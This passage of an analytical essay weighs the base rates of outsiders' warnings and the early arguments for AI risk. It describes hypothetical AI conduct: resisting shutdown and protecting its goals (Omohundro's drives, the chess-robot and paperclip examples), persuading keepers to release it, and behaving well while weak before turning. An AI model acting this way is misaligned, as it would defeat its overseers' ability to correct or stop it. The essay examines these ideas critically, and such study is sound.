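| Asbestos dust | 1898 | Factory inspector | Yes, in medicine | Borne out |
| Leaded petrol | 1922–25 | Chemist, physiologist | No | Borne out |
| Atomic bomb | 1933–39 | Physicist | No | Borne out |
| Population and famine | 1968 | Biologist | Yes, but not about a technology | False |
| CFCs and ozone | 1974 | Chemists | No, though new to the stratosphere | Borne out, worst averted |
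| Grey goo | 1986 | Engineer | Yes, in chemistry | Undecided |
| Y2K | 1970s–1990s | Programmers | No | Averted or exaggerated |
| Collider black holes | 2008 | Former nuclear-medicine worker | Yes | False |

Only three of the eight cases meet the rule: asbestos, grey goo and the colliders. The popular picture of the lone outsider whom experts ignored but who turned out to be right comes mostly from people who were themselves experts. Their cases show that companies and officials often ignore specialists, but we can learn little from them about people without standing.

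### Averted harms and false alarms

If people act on a warning and the predicted harm does not occur, its absence is almost no evidence of whether the warning was true. We would expect the same outcome from a false warning as from a true one with an effective remedy, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as a measured mechanism, early damage, or what happened in a place that did not adopt the remedy.

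For CFCs, all the important evidence exists. Farman's team reported the loss of ozone over Antarctica two years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so the evidence of danger doesn't depend on assuming that the treaty prevented a disaster. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), from IGSD, an environmental policy institute in Washington, reports that the layer is now recovering and compares it with a modelled "world avoided", the atmosphere we would have had without the treaty. Such a model is weaker evidence than a measurement, but this one extends a mechanism that scientists had already observed.

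Y2K is harder to judge. Programmers found and fixed many real faults, so a modest version of the warning was right. But Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less on repairs and had few serious failures, which is evidence against the stronger warning that power grids and banks would collapse. That evidence is weaker because those countries relied less on computers than the United States did and could use software that others had already repaired.

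A clearer example of a false alarm is the American swine flu scare of 1976, which Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. The country's leading flu experts unanimously backed a plan to vaccinate the whole population, and President Ford then called for it. About 40 million of 200 million Americans were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme over cases of a rare neurological disease. The epidemic never came, and vaccination can't explain why, because four-fifths of Americans went without it and the virus didn't reappear anywhere else in the world either.

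The most qualified people available raised that false alarm, and they had reasons to. New flu strains had usually led to epidemics, and two popular theories of flu cycles pointed to the late 1970s. So insiders' warnings have a failure rate too. We would need the failure rates for both insiders and outsiders to know how much an outsider's lack of standing should count against a warning.

### Three entry rules, three base rates

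The eight cases are enough to show how much the entry rule matters. The broadest rule includes any famous warning of large harm, whoever gave it. The outsider rule is the one set out at the start. A narrower version also requires the predicted harm to be the end of the world or close to it, which brings the class closer to the strongest claims about AI. The "share right" excludes Y2K and grey goo because they lack a clear verdict. The last column includes them, counting both first as wrong and then as right.

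| Entry rule | Cases that qualify | Right : wrong | Share right | With unclear cases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any famous warning of large harm | All eight | 4 : 2 | 67% | 50% to 75% |
| Large harm from a technology, mainly outsiders | Asbestos, grey goo, colliders | 1 : 1 | 50% | 33% to 67% |
| The same, and the harm is world-ending | Grey goo, colliders | 0 : 1 | 0% | 0% to 50% |

The same history therefore gives a base rate of two thirds, one half or zero. Classifying individuals differently changes it nearly as much. The outsiders' score falls from 1:1 to 0:1 if Deane counts as an insider because workplace health was her job, and rises to 2:1 if Rowland and Molina count as outsiders because they had not worked on the stratosphere before.

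The samples are also tiny. If we start by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after four successes in six decided cases we can be 95% sure only that the true rate lies between 29% and 90%. After one success in two, the range is 9% to 91%, and after no successes in one, it is 1% to 84%. These calculations also assume that the cases are a random draw from all the warnings ever given, but they are the ones that people remember.

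### The European lists

A longer list of warnings does not necessarily give a better base rate. The best-known one, *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 by the European Environment Agency, an EU body, contains fourteen case studies, including asbestos, CFCs and benzene. In every one, governments had at first treated as harmless something that later proved harmful. The warnings have a success rate of 100% because the editors picked well-known hazards about which enough had since been learned. The editors also looked for needless precautions, asked industry representatives for examples and had Y2K on a short list of candidates, but decided that no suitable examples had emerged.

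Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, went looking for the missing examples. They searched the literature, interviewed specialists and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner reprinted the full list in the agency's second volume in 2013, and its entries add up as follows:

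| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or in dispute | 32 |
| Alarm that no regulator acted on | 11 |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 |
| Remedy carried risks of its own | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, the safety of irradiated food for consumers, and an expected return of southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude from this that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" as a reason to avoid precaution.

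The figure of four depends on a strict definition of a false alarm. The alarm must have led a regulator to act, and later evidence must give at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was wrong, and it frightened many parents out of vaccinating their children. But health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the claim is counted among the 11 alarms on which no regulator acted, rather than as a false alarm. That is reasonable in a study of regulation but would be a serious error in a study of whether warnings are true.

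The share of alarms that were real depends a good deal on how we classify the cases. Among cases with a firm verdict, 28 of 32 alarms were real, or 88%. If we add the 11 unregulated alarms and count them all as false, the share drops to 28 of 43, or 65%. That count is too harsh, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women. If we also count the 32 uncertain cases as false, the share drops to 28 of 75, or 37%.

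Some of the 28 are also open to question. The list classes the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the team labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. He argued that such criteria could class even nonexistent risks as real, and that this might explain why the team found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stand by the main finding.

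Even a perfect sorting of the cases would not produce a base rate for outsiders' warnings. Most of the 88 cases come from a handful of books and websites by critics of regulation, who wrote about alarms big enough to be worth attacking. By the time these critics wrote about a warning, it had usually persuaded some scientists and often a government. The list therefore omits warnings that never got a hearing, and it also omits those, such as the one about leaded petrol, that no critic on the team's reading list disputed. It roughly measures how often people are right when they declare a prominent alarm false. By the team's standard, they were clearly right in 4 of the 88 cases and clearly wrong in 28. That is a poor record for confident debunkers of health and environmental scares, though Cox's objections apply equally to this reading.

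### Clarke and Eddy's checklist

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, a former National Security Council official, tried to identify good warnings in advance. Their book *Warnings* (2017) calls the people who give them Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Clarke had a personal interest in the subject because he had been among the officials most worried about al-Qaeda before the September 2001 attacks.

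*Cultivating Cassandras*, in The Pennsylvania Gazette, describes how investigations after disasters often turn up an expert who saw the disaster coming. Such investigations find only the warnings that were right, because when a warning is wrong, no disaster follows and nobody investigates. A reader, Ralph Gonzalez, made the point in a comment under the article. He wrote that he could start a blog for every major city, forecast a severe slump in each, and be right about a few without deserving any credit.

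The checklist has 24 factors, according to Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, a review of the book. In an interview with Big Think, Clarke groups them under four headings:

- The person giving the warning should be a recognised expert who works from data, has typically never predicted a disaster before, and feels a duty to speak up.
- The decision-makers may have other plans, share responsibility too widely, or lack the training to follow the argument. Harry Markopolos took his calculations about Bernard Madoff's fraud to the US financial regulator six times, and the lawyers there did not understand them.
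- The issue may be complex, enormous or without precedent, all of which make people slow to accept it.
- The critics may attack the data, or they may dismiss the warning without doing so. Some may have taken money from an interested industry.

Many of these factors explain why people would ignore a true warning, but, like mockery, they are about as common when the warning is false. An off-putting personality, also on the list, is probably at least as common among cranks. MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* reports a more useful remark by Clarke, that true Cassandras hand their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong. That resembles Goldman's advice to watch how each side deals with objections. But testing how well any of this works would require scoring a set of failed warners on the same checklist, and the book has no such comparison group.

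Bayesian Investor, a professional investor, applied the checklist to the Madoff warnings in *Book review* (2018). The book counts these among its successes, but the reviewer concluded that the checklist would have given them fairly low priority. For other warnings, the checklist gave "a firm 'maybe'". The book also describes a man who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008. The reviewer observed that thousands of similarly competent people are always warning about some company, and that their good warnings look much like their bad ones.

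The book's chapter on AI is about Yudkowsky, who fits the checklist badly. Clarke told his MIT audience that the warner "has to be a recognized, acknowledged expert in the field" and must have worked from data. Yudkowsky had no such standing, and his case rested on argument because the systems he feared did not exist. He does well on sense of duty and persistence, but a mistaken person can have just as much of both. In an article drawn from the book, Clarke and Eddy ask whether he is a modern Cassandra and leave the question open. They cite Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk in support of his case, though none of them was an AI researcher. In the book, they also write that nearly every expert in the field expected an "intelligence explosion" within seventy years, but Bayesian Investor points out that fewer than half did. Yudkowsky's place in the book is therefore weak evidence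 that he was right, because Clarke and Eddy chose him by judgement, as they say they did throughout, and that judgement relied on a mistaken idea of what experts thought.

In 2017 *Warnings* listed seven dangers that had not yet materialised: pandemics, fast sea-level rise, nuclear winter, asteroid impacts, AI, networked devices and gene editing. This list is more valuable evidence than the checklist because it was made in advance, so hindsight could not have shaped it. A pandemic arrived within three years, though pandemics were probably the safest choice of the seven, since flu had caused them in 1957 and 1968. The other six are undecided, and the list will become more informative as the years pass. For example, Clarke's suggestion that the sea could rise 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075 will be easy to check. The sea has risen about 10 centimetres since satellites began measuring it in 1993.

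### Correcting for forgotten failures

The effect of memory on a base rate can be put in the same form as Bayes' rule:

true odds = remembered odds ÷ M

M is how many times more likely people are to remember a correct warning than a wrong one. Under the outsider rule, the remembered odds that a warning was right were 1:1. If M is 5, the true odds are 1:5, or about 17%. If M is 19, they are 1:19, or 5%, the invented starting figure used earlier. If M is 50, they are 1:50, or about 2%.

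Nobody has measured M. It is probably well above 1, because after a disaster, journalists and lawyers look for people who predicted it. But M is lower when wrong warnings stay famous because they are funny or reached a courtroom, as the collider warning did, and when people heed a warning early enough to prevent the disaster that would have made it memorable. To estimate M, a historian would have to find a record made without regard to outcomes, such as every letter about new technology that a newspaper printed or a ministry received in some past year, and check whether each warning came true.

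Until somebody does that, roughly 2% to 20% is a defensible starting range for an outsider's warning of large harm from a technology, corresponding to values of M from about 50 down to 4. The range is wide, but it is high enough that outsiders deserve a hearing and too low to justify believing one because Deane was right. The starting point matters less once there is good evidence about the particular case. A combined likelihood ratio of 20 would raise a 2% chance to 29% and a 20% chance to 83%. For AI, that evidence has to come from the arguments and the systems themselves.

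A low base rate doesn't settle what to do, either. John Snow persuaded the authorities to remove the handle from a London water pump during the cholera epidemic of 1854, although the Royal College of Physicians had rejected his theory that dirty water spread the disease. As the European Environment Agency notes, if he had been wrong, removing it would have done little more than annoy some residents. Someone who gave Snow a 10% chance of being right should still have removed the handle. The same 10% might not justify an expensive remedy, such as halting a whole industry.

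### Whether extinction has a reference class

People who worry about AI can object to taking a base rate from earlier warnings at all. If any earlier warning of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it. Anyone who counts such warnings will therefore always find that none came true, however dangerous the world is.

The objection is correct about that score. Suppose a share *q* of extinction warnings are true and a true one leaves no survivors. Survivors will find no true warnings in their records whether *q* is 1% or 50%. The zero therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 among survivors, and a sceptic who says "people have always predicted the end of the world, and we are still here" has offered very little evidence. Some philosophers reply that our survival is evidence of a low *q*, since we were more likely to survive in a safe world than in a dangerous one. Philosophers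 have not agreed on whether survivors may reason that way. The dispute makes little practical difference, because so few extinction warnings have ever reached a real test.

But the objection only takes evidence away from the sceptic. It adds none for the person giving the warning, who is left with no track record. Extinction warnings can still be tested, because some evidence about them does not depend on our having survived. For billions of years, cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies than the collider's without harm, but only an undamaged Earth could have people on it to notice. Physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap any dangerous black holes that cosmic rays might make. Those stars still exist, so the danger must be absent or extremely slow. Similarly, when Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that an atomic explosion might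 set fire to the nitrogen in the air, Hans Bethe and others worked through the physics and found that it would not, well before the first test in 1945.

Both of those warnings had a mechanism that physicists could calculate. Where nobody can do the calculation, the base rate for ordinary warnings still limits the probability of extinction, because human extinction caused by a technology is one form of large harm and cannot be more probable than large harm in general. Someone who starts by giving an outsider's warning of large harm a 5% chance of being right must start at 5% or less for extinction, and lower still for the claim that extinction is nearly certain unless people change course.

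## Judge the early arguments by what was known in the 2000s

In the 2000s, anyone who wanted to show that an outsider's warning about AI was more likely to be right than most outsiders' warnings had to rely mostly on argument, because nobody had a dangerous machine to examine. To judge those arguments fairly, we have to use only what was known in about 2008. A reader then knew that a computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, that no program could keep up an ordinary conversation, and that AI researchers had a long history of promising too much. Some of the best criticisms were published later, but we can still use those that rely on nothing learned after 2008, since a careful reader could have thought of them at the time.

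### The arguments in print

I. J. Good's 1965 argument was the oldest, and Vinge introduced it to a younger audience by quoting it in 1993. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would be a better designer than the people who built it and could presumably design something better than itself. That machine could do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good's tone was hopeful. According to organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he thought human survival depended on building such a machine early.

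Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives, and that someone could build one whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It would also resist any change to that goal, because an agent judges every option by its current goal, and replacing that goal would make it less likely to be achieved. Programmers who made a mistake in the goal might therefore be unable to fix it. Bostrom imagined the machine turning the Earth, and later parts of space, into paperclip factories.

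He added that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take "days rather than years", and that the first superintelligence might have no rival. He also said it might persuade its keepers to release it, even if they let it communicate only by text. His "preliminary experimental evidence" for this was a web page by Yudkowsky about a role-playing exercise. The exercise is weak evidence, though the idea is plausible without it.

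Yudkowsky had drafted a longer treatment by August 2006. Oxford University Press published it in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in a collection that Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of no major works on the subject to cite. He spent much of the chapter warning against assuming that an AI would think like a person, since possible minds vary far more than human ones do. He also warned against inferring what a machine would do from what it could do, which he called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that is no reason to expect one. He applied this to his own side as well, noting that an AI's ability to wipe out humanity does not show that it would.

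Yudkowsky therefore needed a separate reason to expect bad goals, and he described two. Programmers might succeed in building what they intended but be wrong about what was good, for example by building an AI to enforce a political system they mistakenly thought would make people happy. Or the system might not do what they thought it did. To illustrate the second, he told a story about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. It sorted another 100 photographs perfectly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admitted in a note that the story might be apocryphal.

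He used it against Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, who had proposed training machines to recognise human happiness in faces and voices and making that happiness their basic motive. Yudkowsky argued that such a machine might behave well while it was weak, then fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces once it had the power. Hibbard replied that the analogy did not apply to learning from rewards in general, and that he had already replaced the proposal with one that used human agreement to train the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky had shown Hibbard the draft, and he printed a link to the reply. By Goldman's standard, that is a modestly good sign of how he dealt with objections.

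Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had worked on machine learning, tried to explain why almost any goal might lead to harmful behaviour. He published *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) in the proceedings of a 2008 conference on general AI. His *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) summarises the argument, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

1. An intelligent system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it.
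2. Better software or hardware helps with nearly any goal, so a powerful enough system will try to improve itself and will treat barriers as problems to solve.
3. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. A self-improving system will remove such inconsistencies and end up maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
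4. If its utility function (its scale of values) changed, its future versions would pursue something else, so it will protect the one it has.
5. A robot that someone has switched off wins no more games, so it will resist being switched off.
6. More space, time, energy and matter help with nearly any goal, so it will try to get them, whoever that hurts.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because he expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. He granted three exceptions to step 4. A system might have a peculiar utility function that refers to itself, might delete unused parts of a very large utility function to save storage, or might add a taste for revenge to deter attackers. Carl Shulman, whose comments led Omohundro to expand the paper, suggested the revenge exception. Waser, also writing in 2008, disputed this whole account, arguing that intelligent behaviour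 tends towards ethics.

### How much depended on a fast takeoff

These arguments describe a machine that improves itself, has a mistake in its goals, and cannot be corrected. The claim that it cannot be corrected depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI improves over decades, people can find mistakes in weak systems and fix them before building strong ones, and any one system may have rivals. Yudkowsky largely accepted this. He wrote that if no single bad AI could cause a global catastrophe, it might be enough for most AIs to be friendly, and researchers could learn from each other's successes. If AI improved in a sudden jump, researchers would have to get the first AI to make that jump right at the first attempt.

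Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, makes the same diagnosis in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He says fast takeoff was arguably the central premise of the classic arguments, because writers often established it first and based the rest of their argument on it.

Yudkowsky's main analogy for a fast takeoff was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. What mattered there was *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. Yudkowsky suggested thinking of self-improvement in the same way. If each improvement leads to *k* more, then a single improvement leads in the end to a total of

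1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), as long as *k* is below 1.

In his two examples, progress stops after about 1,667 improvements when *k* = 0.9994 but never stops when *k* = 1.0006. So a very small change near the threshold can have enormous effects, and someone watching steady progress beforehand might get no warning.

But the analogy does not show that *k* is above 1 for AI, or that it would stay there once a machine had used up the easy improvements. It also leaves the speed open. At *k* = 1.0006, the number of improvements per round doubles about every 1,155 rounds, which takes less than 20 minutes if a round lasts a second and about 22 years if it lasts a week. Yudkowsky partly answered this by arguing that physics allows a mind to run a million times faster than a brain, fitting a year of thought into 31 seconds. That would speed up progress if thinking were the bottleneck,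 but would help much less if the machine had to wait for experiments or new chips.

He also pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to the brain took our ancestors "from caves to skyscrapers". Critics on the Extropians' list had disputed this argument ten years earlier. In a 1998 thread, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, one participant called the rise of the Cro-Magnons "a very sharp event". Another replied that it was short only compared with a million years, and that the Cro-Magnon population had not grown a hundredfold in a few years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* later added that evolution does not seem to have been selecting for the things humans are unusually good at. Engineers who aimed at those abilities directly might therefore build a series of humanlike machines somewhat worse than humans well before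 they built a better one.

Yudkowsky admitted that he could not do a precise calculation, but wrote that in his opinion sharp jumps were likely. He also had a practical reason to assume them, since precautions designed for a sudden jump should still work if progress turned out to be slow. That is sensible planning, but it isn't evidence that a jump will happen. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question online in late 2008, so interested readers could already find the case against him. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later agreed that people had made very little attempt to treat Good's thesis formally. He said the key issue was the return on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much further improvement a machine gets from making itself smarter, which is essentially the number that was missing in 2008.

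### How much depended on fixed goals

Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would protect its goal if it had "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal". He noted that people often have no obvious top goal, so the reasoning need not apply to us. He still recommended giving a superintelligence a top goal, because a friendly one would then be as hard to dislodge as an unfriendly one. The condition matters because a machine with a loose collection of habits and instructions might never behave like the paperclip maker.

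Omohundro's third step was meant to remove the condition by showing that any powerful system would modify itself to have consistent preferences. It is probably his weakest step. The theorem he used shows that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising some utility function, but it doesn't specify which one. A robot that lets its owner switch it off could be maximising a utility function that gives a high value to letting its owner do so. Garfinkel cites Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who later argued that theorems of this kind imply little or nothing about how AI systems will behave.

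Suppose the chess robot values only games won, expects to win *N* more if it stays on, and has a probability *p* of avoiding being switched off if it resists. Resisting is worth *pN* and submitting is worth nothing, so it resists however small *p* is. If the designers subtract a penalty *c* for resisting, it resists only if *pN* is greater than *c*. If it could play ten million more games and win them all, and has a 1% chance of success, the penalty must be worth more than 100,000 wins. Designers who underestimate what the robot can do will set the penalty too low, as Omohundro feared. But if they give it a goal that covers only tonight's match, *N* is tiny and a small penalty is enough. The argument is therefore strong only for machines with open-ended goals.

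Designers might also use rules. Wilks discussed a fictional AI president that had to pursue the greatest good of the greatest number, and objected that a programmer could equally well make it obey rules such as "thou shalt not steal". Omohundro argued that a clever system would find a way round such constraints, for example by building a second machine to do what it could not do itself. But his argument assumes that the system still has some goal that the rule obstructs.

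A more basic objection is that a chess program cannot do any of the things Omohundro describes. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) points out that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of chess positions it searches. Stealing computers and disabling the off switch are not legal moves, so the program can't choose them, however much computing power it has. This is correct about the chess programs of 2008, and it counts against Omohundro's claim that his argument covers nearly every sufficiently powerful system, whatever its design. But he defined an intelligent system as a robot that plans its actions in the world, and the objection doesn't refute his argument about those robots. A reader in 2008 could not have known whether anyone would build such general-purpose agents.

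The early arguments also left open how likely the dangers were. Bostrom showed at most that someone could build a paperclip maximiser, but engineers do not pick goals at random. Yudkowsky's tank story partly answers this objection by describing a way well-meaning people could give a machine the wrong goal without noticing. But nobody knew how often this would happen, or how often people would catch it in time.

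A reasonable argument remained even without a fast takeoff or a guaranteed fixed goal. If people build capable systems that act in the world, some of those systems may pursue aims their makers did not intend, and the better they are at planning, the harder they may be to correct. Wiener had reached a similar conclusion from a checkers program in 1960. This argument supports claim (b), unintended aims, and makes (c), catastrophe, a possibility worth investigating, but it falls far short of supporting (d), near-certain catastrophe. Garfinkel reports that Yudkowsky recalled having put the chance of doom at around 50% by the early 2010s, which is much higher than these arguments justified.

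### Forecasts that were already going wrong

A layperson who could not follow all this could still check how the advocates' earlier forecasts were doing. Garfinkel collects several of Yudkowsky's.

In an essay he last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying the planet would arrive "no later than 2010", and he thought its deliberate misuse was virtually certain. He believed people would probably die out unless superintelligence came first. According to Garfinkel, this was a substantial part of why the Singularity Institute was founded. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team to build an AI that would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". That year the institute also described Flare, a new programming language for building AI, under the heading "Earth Needs Flare". It promised concepts never seen before and solutions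 to problems that no other language could realistically handle.

Not all of this had failed by 2008, because Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast had two years left and his range for transhuman AI had twelve. But nobody had anything like the nanotechnology he described, the institute had nothing resembling a human-level AI, and Flare had not led to one. A fair reader would have judged his central guesses very probably wrong. The nanotechnology forecast is easier to score than Drexler's original grey goo warning, because Yudkowsky gave a date.

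Garfinkel points out that Yudkowsky's 1999 nanotechnology forecast closely resembles his current view of AI. In both cases he was highly confident that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone. Garfinkel concedes that it may be unfair to bring up something so old, and Yudkowsky's defenders can say that he was only about twenty at the time. But youth is a weaker defence of his later views. As late as 2005, when he was in his mid-twenties, he thought a very small team of brilliant people could build general AI using his theory of it.

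A better defence is that Garfinkel cherry-picked the examples, as he says himself. He also says that a complete survey would give a more positive impression, and thinks there is about a 50% chance that he will want to correct something in the post. A critic can find a few embarrassing forecasts by almost anyone who forecasts a lot, whether or not that person is right about the main question, so choosing examples this way moves the likelihood ratio back towards 1.

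Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to the whole approach in the comments on the post. He wrote that a mixed track record is "the price of entry" for people who break new ground, and that many people have cleaner records because they never made any big claims. Garfinkel replied that whether someone is an unusually original thinker is a separate question from whether his probability estimates deserve unusual weight.

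Both men have a point, but about different decisions. Originality matters when we choose which ideas to look into, and calibration, meaning how well someone's stated probabilities match what happens, matters when we decide how much to spend. Shah argued in the same discussion that if AI were 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic would save humanity in only one future in 10,000, and almost nobody should work on it. If the chance were 50%, that work would keep at least half its value. Ngo suggested correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then taking the corrected view seriously. That is reasonable, though being early can also be a sign of overconfidence, because someone who habitually believes things before the evidence warrants it will sometimes be first to a true belief.

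The Extropians, the technology enthusiasts among whom Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued in the 1990s, show the same mixture. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, read through their archive and was surprised at how much of the modern discussion of AI and existential risk they had already covered by 1996. He also reviewed forecasts from 1995 in which Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five others estimated when people would have indefinite biological lifespans and machines that reproduce by consuming asteroids. Neither existed in 2008, and neither exists now. People in this group could be a decade ahead on AI risk while also predicting dates for things that no engineer knew how to begin developing.

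*Futurism's Track Record*, which gives one reader's impressions of many past forecasts rather than a systematic survey, found that futurists tend to be much better at judging what is feasible than when it will arrive. If that is true, missed dates are only weak evidence against the eventual arrival of very capable AI, because even people who are right about feasibility miss them. But it also found that futurists have little ability to predict a technology's long-term social consequences, and claim (c) is a prediction of that kind.

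### What the profession thought

The AI profession did give an opinion at about this time. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on AI's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, all prominent in machine learning or robotics. They met at Asilomar in California, on the model of a 1975 meeting there where biologists discussed the risks of their own work on recombinant DNA.

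Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested reassuring the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Its members were leading researchers who had been asked almost exactly the right question, so a layperson in 2009 should have given their answer real weight.

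It still matters how the panel reached its verdict. Its document was an interim report, and a reader of *LessWrong* who looked for published reasons behind the reassurance found none. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Bart Selman, the Cornell computer scientist who chaired the panel with Horvitz, recalls a general feeling that developments needed careful study but no urgent action. He writes that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that the panel felt they were too alarmist and perhaps overhyped. That suggests the source and tone of the warnings affected how the panel received them. If so, a layperson who already gave the warnings low odds because they came from outsiders should be careful about lowering those odds again because of the panel's verdict, which may partly rest on the same fact.

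Hibbard had technical training and was not reassured. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), he quoted the panel's advice and disagreed with it, as he did with Ray Kurzweil's claim that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us". Yudkowsky had attacked Hibbard's own plan for safe AI, so Hibbard was not one of the followers in Goldman's story of the guru. His agreement that there was a threat is therefore some evidence, although he was one person and had been thinking about the subject for years.

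### An illustrative calculation

We can now combine the tests from the position of a reader in about 2009. The claim is that AI poses a serious risk worth sustained study, which is much weaker than saying that catastrophe is likely. All the numbers are invented for illustration. The starting figure of 5% is within the 2% to 20% range suggested by earlier technological warnings.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
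|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds for an outsider's warning | – | 1:19 | 5% |
| Failed and failing forecasts | ½ | 1:38 | 2.6% |
| Arguments that survive scrutiny, with precursors inside the field | 4 | 2:19 | 9.5% |
| Experts' silence, if hardly anyone had looked | ½ | 1:19 | 5% |
| Experts' silence, if they had looked and refuted the claim | 1/10 | 1:95 | 1% |

The last two rows are alternatives, and each starts from 9.5%. The ratio of ½ for the forecasts means that bad forecasts are twice as common among people whose main warning is wrong as among those whose warning is right. This ratio would be lower if Garfinkel had drawn his examples at random. The ratio of 4 reflects what was left of the argument without fast takeoff and fixed goals, and the similar conclusions Wiener and Good had already reached. Most cranks' arguments do much worse under examination. The ratio is still modest because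 clever people can also build a plausible argument for something false when no experiment has tested it.

Silence is weak evidence against the claim even if hardly anyone had looked, because a serious danger is a little more likely than an imaginary one to attract attention. It is strong evidence if experts had studied the arguments and found a fatal mistake. The AAAI panel falls between these cases because its members had considered the subject but had not published a refutation that others could check. Someone who thought the two readings equally likely would give the claim a probability of about 3%. We can tell which reading is closer to the truth only by examining the dismissals.

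The starting probability matters as much as any of this evidence. In the more favourable case the three ratios cancel out, so someone who began at 2% or 20% would end at the same figure. If experts had refuted the claim, 2% would fall to about 0.4% and 20% to about 5%.

### Study, funding or alarm

At 1%, it would have been sensible to study the question, starting with why the experts were confident. Whether the figure should have been 1% or 5% depended on whether somebody had a good refutation, and finding out would have taken little work. A few researchers could have asked the panel's members which step of the argument they rejected and why, then published the answers.

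At 5% there was a case for funding as well. The 5% is the probability that the risk is serious, so it has to be multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it is. If that were one in ten, another invented figure, the overall chance would be 0.5%. Governments were already paying astronomers to look for large asteroids, although the chance that one would threaten civilisation within a century was well below 0.1%. The comparison is imperfect, because astronomers know that asteroids hit the Earth and can calculate how often, but it is enough to justify a modest research programme, preferably in several places and partly run by people who doubted the claim. Yudkowsky's forecasts were a reason not to give all the money to his institute, but a much weaker reason to refuse to fund the subject.

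Neither figure would have justified alarm, in the sense of telling the public that catastrophe was close or trying to stop AI research. It also wasn't clear whether an alarmed person should try to speed AI up or slow it down. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that the way to minimise overall risk was to build superintelligence, "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect us from dangers such as nanotechnology. Yudkowsky also wanted friendly AI to come before nanotechnology, and he doubted that restricting AI researchers' use of supercomputers would help. Someone who accepted the warning and followed the advice that came with it would have tried to make AI arrive sooner.

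## Find out why the concern was dismissed as crankery

A reader in 2009 who was deciding whether the warning about AI had a 5% or a 1% chance of being right needed to know why experts were ignoring it. Critics' public statements from about 2005 to 2016 are useful evidence on this, because anyone with a refutation would probably have used it.

Some critics named a step in the argument and explained why it failed. Others marked the idea as low in status by likening it to a religion or calling its supporters unserious. A layperson can learn very little from such labels, or from mockery in general. Many critics did both, so it takes some work to separate their reasons from their labels.

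### Labels

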